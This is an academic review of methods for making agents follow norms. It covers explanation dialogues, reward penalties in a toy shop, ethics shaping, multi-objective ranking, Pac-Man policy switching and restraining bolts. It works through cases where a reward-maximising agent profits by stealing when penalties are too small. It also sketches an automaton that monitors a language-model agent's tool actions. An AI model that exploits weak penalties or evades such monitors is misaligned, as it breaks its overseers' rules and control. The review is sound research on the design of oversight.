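The claim that explicit norms make an agent accountable needs evidence that people can question such an agent and understand its answers. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a simulated robot that shops for its owner. The owner wants glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. It has a rule to leave with both items and a higher-priority rule not to leave with anything it hasn't bought, and it buys the glasses.

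Kasenberg and colleagues set out the underlying algorithm in 2020. Given a question of the form "why φ?", the robot proceeds as follows.

1. If φ is false, it corrects the questioner. Asked why it didn't buy anything, it answers that it bought the glasses.
2. If no possible trajectory makes φ false, it says so. It could not have bought everything.
3. Otherwise it adds ¬φ to its norms at the highest priority, plans again, and compares the violations in the new trajectory with those in the real one.

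When asked why it did not leave with everything, the robot finds that it could have done so by buying the watch and taking the glasses without paying, and it replies that this would have broken more important rules. On request, it names the actions and rules involved. If an alternative is no worse than what it did, such as buying the watch instead of the glasses, it says so.

The algorithm also looks for the shortest proof that a trajectory broke a norm. Each proof is a list of propositions that were true or false at particular steps. Three facts about one step are enough to prove shoplifting: the robot has left the shop, it is holding the glasses, and it has not bought them. In the 2020 version, the spoken answers did not yet use these lists.

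In the 2019 study, 89 people recruited online each read five transcripts and rated the robot on a five-point scale. One group saw the full explanations. A second group saw vague answers, for example that the alternative would have broken more important rules, without being told what the alternative was. A third group saw the same content as the first, but with the formulas translated word for word into awkward English.

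| The participant's rating | Full explanations against vague answers | Full explanations against literal formulas |
|---|---|---|
| understands what the robot is trying to communicate | higher (p < 0.001) | higher (p < 0.001) |
| understands how the robot makes decisions | higher (p = 0.001) | higher (p < 0.001) |
| trusts the robot to obey norms in a principled way | no significant difference (p = 0.060) | higher (p = 0.004) |

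The study gives good evidence that wording matters. A formula that is readable in principle helped people no more than a vague answer until the system translated it into natural English. The evidence about trust is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Kasenberg and colleagues write that the results confirmed their hypotheses on trust, but one of the two comparisons missed the significance threshold. In 2020 they added that the ratings should not count as support for the explanation algorithm itself, because the versions compared used the same algorithm and differed mainly in language.

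The ratings also measure how well people think they understand the robot. Participants did not have to predict its next action or find a fault in its rules, tasks that would be closer to holding it to account. All three versions described a robot with norms, so the study cannot show that norms make an agent more accountable than rewards do. A reward maximiser that has models of its rewards and environment could also compute the best alternative and report how much less reward that alternative would have produced. Norms have the advantage of letting the robot identify which rule the alternative would have broken.

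Accountability also requires that people can correct the agent. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), a user can add a norm by saying "you must" or "you must not" and remove one by saying "you may" or "you don't have to". A user can also ask the robot to suppose that a norm did not exist, hear what it would then have done, and make the change permanent. This could help when an apprentice has inferred the wrong formula. For example, the apprentice in CleaningWorld would explain that it used a mop because of a norm that the room must always be clean, and its owner could then add a norm against mopping. With a neural reward model, the owner would have no comparable sentence to object to.

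Kasenberg and colleagues did not test the dialogue system on users. The system gives new norms priority over old ones, so a careless instruction to bring everything, whatever happens, could override the rule against theft. The researchers suggest letting only trusted users remove norms and perhaps making some moral norms permanent.

Both the explanations and the dialogue assume a deterministic world. If the care-home robot takes the safer route but still slips into the bedroom, comparing its trajectory with one alternative cannot show that it made the right choice and had bad luck. Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how an agent should explain such cases.

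The language system also handles only simple norms, with a single "always" or "eventually" in front of a list of conditions joined by "and". The consent norm has "next" and "until" inside "always", so the robot could not state it to the patient. Norms that depend on the past are the main argument for using temporal logic instead of ordinary rewards, but the system cannot yet put them into words.

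## Training a reinforcement learner to comply with norms

If an agent already learns from rewards, its designer can add a norm without a planner or a formula by subtracting from the reward whenever the agent breaks the norm. Whether this works depends on how much the agent gains by breaking it.

### What a penalty can do in ShopWorld

Arnold and colleagues describe an imaginary shop called ShopWorld. An agent with 50 dollars can pick up a trinket, put it down, buy it for 30 dollars or leave. The trinket is worth 60 dollars to the agent, and each step in the shop carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent that leaves with the trinket without paying has stolen it, and with some probability p it is caught and loses 100. They ran no experiment, but we can work out the best policy from their numbers if we assume that a caught thief keeps the trinket and ignore the small time penalty.

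- Buying earns 60 − 30 = 30.
- Stealing earns 60 − 100p on average.
- Leaving empty-handed earns 0.

Stealing is therefore the best policy whenever p is below 0.3. If the shop takes the trinket back from a caught thief, stealing earns 60 − 160p and the threshold drops to about 0.19.

The designer could increase the fine, but it has to exceed 30/p, which is 600 at p = 0.05 and 3,000 at p = 0.01. In a simulator, the designer can instead penalise the theft itself, whether or not anyone notices it, and a penalty above 30 is enough. But if the price of the trinket rises to 45, a penalty of 40 no longer works, because stealing earns 60 − 40 = 20 and buying earns only 15.

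An enormous penalty can deter even honest purchases. Suppose the till fails to record one payment in a hundred, and the penalty is 5,000. An honest purchase then earns 30 − 0.01 × 5,000 = −20 on average, so the agent leaves without buying anything.

A penalty can therefore make theft unprofitable when prices and error rates are known, but it cannot rule out theft for every possible price. ShopWorld is also an easy case because its state records whether the agent has paid, so applying the penalty requires no memory of earlier steps.

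Arnold and colleagues propose that the agent should maximise reward only over the actions that best satisfy its norms. In their example, a three-by-three grid has two goals, and a norm forbids the nearer one. The agent learns the route to the other goal, no matter how large the reward at the forbidden goal is.

### Penalties taken from human behaviour

A shopping robot should also report wet floors, help lost children and do many other things that no designer will list in full. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) therefore derive penalties and rewards from records of ordinary human behaviour, even if the people recorded were not doing the robot's task. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so an action people almost never take in a given state is probably wrong there, and one they nearly always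 take is probably a duty.

From the records, the method estimates the probability H(a) that a person would take action a in the current state, and compares it with the agent's own probability Q(a). It then adds one of the following amounts to the agent's ordinary reward for a:

- −c₁D, if Q(a) is above H(a) and H(a) is below a threshold close to zero;
- +c₂D, if Q(a) is below H(a) and H(a) is above a high threshold;
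- 0 in all other cases.

The designer chooses c₁ and c₂. D is the relative entropy Σ Q(a) ln(Q(a)/H(a)). Suppose a baby is lying in the robot's way. People walk into it with probability 0.02 and pass it on either side with probability 0.49 each, while the robot walks into it with probability 0.8 and passes on either side with probability 0.1 each. D is then about 2.63, so with c₁ = 1 the robot loses 2.63 for walking into the baby. The penalty vanishes once the robot's probability of doing so falls to 0.02. Nothing then offsets the advantage of the shorter route, so the robot could start walking into the baby more often until the penalty applies again.

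Wu and Lin tested the method in three small worlds of their own.

- In *Grab a Milk*, a robot crosses a 10 × 10 room with 16 babies in it. It should comfort the five that are crying and avoid the others. The robot earns 20 for reaching the milk and loses 1 for every other step. With shaping it did better on both counts, and it comforted more babies than the simulated people did. The extra duties hardly slowed its learning.
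- In *Driving and Avoiding*, a car loses 20 for a collision, gains 0.5 for driving straight and should avoid injured cats. Shaping clearly reduced the number of cats hit, with no significant change in reward or collisions.
- In *Driving and Rescuing*, the car should pick up elderly people with dementia by driving to where they are. It rescued more of them with shaping, for a slightly lower reward.

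Wu and Lin plot the violation counts without stating the numbers, and report only the best parameter settings. A bigger problem is that none of the data came from people. Wu and Lin generated it with random walks that followed the desired rules, with probability 0.95 in the first test. The experiments therefore show that a learner can recover rules from data that follow them, but they don't show that rare actions in real records are usually wrong. For example, real shoppers seldom climb a ladder to reach a shelf, so a robot could incur a penalty for climbing one even if doing so were acceptable.

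The data also determine which norm takes priority when norms conflict. When a car and a cat are both in the way, the simulated drivers prioritize sparing the cat because the researchers wrote that rule into the generator.

Changes to the environment are harder to handle. In *Grab a Milk*, the state consists only of the robot's coordinates, so if the babies moved, the human records and the learned policy would still refer to their old positions. A norm such as "never walk into a quiet baby" would still apply.

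Wu and Lin respond to the objection that rewards cannot teach temporally complex norms by suggesting that only recent records be kept for each state, so that a penalty disappears when people give up the norm behind it. This handles norms that change over time, but not norms that depend on the past. In the three-state example from the previous section, the right action in one state alternates. People who obeyed the norms would take each action half the time, so neither threshold would be crossed and the learner would receive no shaping.

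### An ethical objective ranked first

*Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through MORL* (2021) describes adding an external reward for good behaviour, or a penalty for bad behaviour, as common practice. Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) instead gives each transition a separate reward for each objective. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) describe a series of papers by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that assign a separate reward function to each value and rank the values from most to least important. The agent maximises these rewards in lexicographic order. Its own task counts as the "value of achievement", which never ranks first.

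A designer can often reproduce such a ranking with an ordinary learner by using a suitably weighted sum of the objectives as its reward. In ShopWorld, the ethical reward could be −1 for theft and 0 otherwise, multiplied by a weight w and added to the task reward. Any w above 30 then deters theft, even if thieves are never caught. Instead of setting a penalty by hand, the designer states the ranking and an algorithm can find the weight. If the trinket's price rises to 45, the ranking stays the same and only the weight needs recalculating. As with weighted norms, though, tiny differences in risk require enormous weights.

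One test of this approach used a game called Public Civility, with a separate objective for ethics. Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025), in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, class it as a small-scale toy problem. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* applied the same weighted sum to Pac-Man and used a theorem prover to check which actions complied. The norms required Pac-Man to be "benevolent", which was more complex than the ban on eating ghosts but led to the same behaviour. A second multi-objective method learned the same optimal policy.

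### Switching between two policies

The ban on eating ghosts comes from Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. Their agent learns two policies for Pac-Man, one that maximises the game score and one that imitates demonstrators who avoid eating ghosts. A third component chooses between the two at every step.

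The demonstrations came from a program trained with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost. It made a random move 3 percent of the time to imitate human error. IRL used 100 demonstrations to infer a reward for each of four events. The last column shows these rewards rescaled to the same total size as the game's own.

| Event | Reward in the game | Inferred reward, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| eating a dot | +10 | about +3 |
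| winning | +500 | about +53 |
| eating a scared ghost | +200 | about −930 |
| losing | −500 | about −225 |

IRL correctly inferred that the demonstrators avoided eating ghosts, but the researchers had made this easier by choosing "ghosts eaten" as one of the four features. The inferred penalty for eating a ghost was also too large, at about four times the penalty for losing, compared with at most twice in the reward behind the demonstrations.

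The component that switches between the policies is a *contextual bandit*, a simple learner that picks one of a few options on the basis of some features of the situation. Here the only feature, apart from a constant, is the distance to the nearest scared ghost. After each step, the option it picked receives the score

λ (r_C + γV_C) + (1 − λ)(r_R + γV_R),

where r_C and r_R are the inferred reward and the game reward for that step, and V_C and V_R are the values of the next state under the constrained policy and the score-maximising one. The user sets λ between 0 and 1.

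Pac-Man ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was above 0.22. A rough calculation explains this abrupt change. If only the immediate rewards for eating a ghost count, the points and the penalty for the violation balance when 930λ = 200(1 − λ), which gives λ = 0.18. Below that value the points outweigh the penalty, so λ works like the size of the fine in ShopWorld.

With moderate values of λ, the agent followed the score-maximising policy until it ate a power pellet, then followed the constrained policy while any ghost was scared. Noothigattu and colleagues call this interpretable because an observer can see which policy the agent is following at each step, but the two policies themselves remain opaque.

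The tests of the normative supervisor also used Pac-Man with 97 dots and a ban on eating ghosts, which allows a rough comparison.

| Agent | Ghosts eaten per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Noothigattu and colleagues: score-maximising policy | not stated | 1,676 |
| Noothigattu and colleagues: constrained policy | 0.03 | 1,269 |
| Policy without the supervisor | 1.74 | 1,608 |
| Same policy with the supervisor | 0.043 | 1,210 |

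Each method reduced the score by about 400 points, or a quarter. With the supervisor, the ghosts that Pac-Man no longer ate had been worth 1.74 × 200 = 348 points, so most of the loss comes from the norm itself and would occur with any method that enforced it. The figures do not show which method is better, because the research groups trained their own policies and the ghosts may have moved differently. Wu and Lin's driving tests and the Public Civility game share no domain with these experiments or with each other, so their results cannot be compared even roughly.

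Of the two Pac-Man methods, the supervisor needs only a new rule when norms change, whereas the constrained policy needs new demonstrations and training. Conflicts between norms are also harder to control with switching. If the demonstrators followed two norms, the constrained policy would combine them in whatever proportion IRL inferred, and λ could only weigh the mixture against the score. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning λ from demonstrations and using differences between demonstrators, but leave both for future work.

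### Restraining bolts

None of these methods keeps a record of the past beyond what the state contains. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) adds such a record with a device named after the restraining bolts that control droids in *Star Wars*. The bolt is separate from the agent and observes different features of the world. It contains a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ) of a temporal formula and a reward. The formulas use LTL on finite traces or a more expressive extension, LDL on finite traces, which can also describe regular patterns such as "every second time".

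Their example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot has the locations of the items and the people. The bolt requires it to serve exactly one drink and one snack to each person and no alcohol to minors, so the bolt needs data on each guest's identity, age and previous servings.

1. The bolt runs one finite automaton for each formula and updates it after every step.
2. It tells the agent the current automaton states, but not the ages or identities.
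3. Whenever the events so far satisfy φᵢ, the agent receives rᵢ in addition to its ordinary reward. For a task that ends, the designer can include a *Done* proposition in the formula, so that the agent receives the reward only at the end.
4. An ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning learns a policy for the product MDP.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that learning in the product is enough, so an agent with no memory of its own can still learn to stop serving a guest who has already had a drink.

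The separation is convenient because the bolt's designer needs no model of the agent, only the rough size of its rewards. But the agent has to connect violations to something it can observe. The agent can learn not to serve beer in a particular corner if a minor always sits there, but if the guests change places every evening, the penalty will look random to it.

The rewards also have to be large enough. In ShopWorld, suppose a bolt gives the agent a reward of r at the end for leaving without an unpaid trinket. For honesty to be optimal whatever the chance of being caught, r must be above 30, the same threshold as for a penalty. De Giacomo and colleagues treat the choice of reward scale as outside the scope of their paper.

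In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues adapted the bolt to social, legal and ethical norms by replacing rewards for compliance with penalties for violations. Penalizing each violation gives an agent a reason to keep complying after it has broken a norm once, which it would lack if it were rewarded only for a perfect record.

AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) lists several limitations of these *normative restraining bolts*. Designers had to find the penalties by trial and error, which was especially awkward when norms conflicted. Every change to the norms required retraining, and the best policy was not guaranteed to minimise violations.

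Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, address these problems by treating each norm as a separate objective. The designer ranks the norms in their *ordered* bolts, and an algorithm then selects the weights. They also claim that the method supports norm updates and gives formal guarantees on minimising violations. The method combines the memory of an automaton with the ranking used by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which makes it the closest of these methods to Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner. The main differences are that the agent learns from experience instead of using a known model, and that the designer ranks the norms instead of setting weights.

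A bolt only reads a sequence of events, so it could in principle also monitor a language model that sends e-mails or edits files through software tools. The rule "send nothing until the user has approved it" becomes ¬*send* W *approved*, where W is the "weak until" operator. A small automaton could follow the log of actions and either block a premature *send* or penalise it during training. Blocking guarantees that the action doesn't happen, but may leave the agent without a useful next step, as happened to Pac-Man when the supervisor removed the moves its policy preferred. A penalty can teach the agent to ask for approval first, but only makes violations less likely. Either way, someone has to write the formula and decide which messages count as approval.

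Larger studies have trained or tested language models on ethical choices in text-based scenarios. Vishwanath and Slavkovik report the criticism that one such benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, gives no philosophical justification for its definitions of disutility and power-seeking. Writing a rule as a formula makes explicit what counts as a violation, but does not justify that definition.

### Philosophical objections to moral rewards

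Vishwanath and Slavkovik write that current AI is arguably utilitarian by design, because it always maximises or minimises some number. They add that designers can still build in norms and constraints. A reward function can indeed penalise theft as such, whatever its consequences, but the agent still adds up its penalties. If stealing once today would prevent it from stealing twice tomorrow, an agent that minimises total penalties steals today. Many people would say that a prohibition on theft forbids this trade. Ranking the norm above the task does not prevent it, because the trade is between violations of the same norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost permits it too. A supervisor that checks each action separately would block today's theft.

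Knoks and Slavkovik object that a single number cannot represent reasons. Suppose you can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, and it explains why you should apologise to your friend afterwards. If the agent's reward for the rescue is 90, that could mean 90 with no promise involved, or 100 for saving the child minus 10 for breaking the promise. A separate reward for each value keeps the −10 visible.

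For this reason, Knoks and Slavkovik prefer the approach of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues to policy switching. The inferred reward in Pac-Man combines points for eating dots and winning with the penalty for eating ghosts, so they see no separate standard for calling the constrained policy moral. The objection is sound, but a designer could address it by taking the game's reward as given and inferring only the constraint, as inverse constrained learning does.

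They also object to fixed rankings. A child's life outweighs a dinner promise, but in other situations a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. They also find it odd to count achievement as an ethical value. If it ranks above any other value, the agent will sometimes pursue its own task at the expense of morality. The problem with fixed rankings applies to ranked temporal norms as well, although a formula can include the circumstances in which a promise no longer binds. Knoks and Slavkovik do not regard their criterion as decisive.

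Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, criticise rules and rewards alike. In their view, rules are brittle in ambiguous or changing situations, and a single reward hides trade-offs between values that have no common scale. They propose that designers should aim for virtues, meaning stable dispositions that persist when incentives change. To measure this, they let T be the average of some indicator of virtue, such as honesty, over the agent's behaviour, and compute

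ρ = T after a change / T before it.

In ShopWorld, a learner trained with p = 0.4 always buys the trinket, so its honesty score T is 1. If p falls to 0.1 and the agent keeps learning, it switches to stealing and ρ is 0. If it has stopped learning, it keeps buying and ρ is 1, although it is honest only because of the old risk of getting caught. The test is therefore informative only if the agent can adapt to the new incentives. The ratio ρ also has to be reported with T, because an agent that is honest 10 percent of the time before and after the change also has a ρ of 1.

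One method they recommend, *affinity-based* reinforcement learning, subtracts λL from the expected reward, where L is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of a virtuous model policy. With p = 0.1, stealing earns 20 more than buying. If the model policy always buys, the agent's best policy is to steal with probability 10/λ (for λ of at least 10), which is 10 percent at λ = 100 and 1 percent at λ = 1,000. The agent's honesty still depends on the profit from theft, since a trinket that made theft twice as profitable would double this probability.

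Ghasemi and Crowley would still keep some rules. In the design they sketch, a guard first enforces non-negotiable constraints, which they recommend expressing in temporal logic, and the agent then chooses between a virtue-oriented policy and a utilitarian one. They leave open whether a reinforcement learner can ultimately avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single reward, and suggest that if it cannot, the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning.
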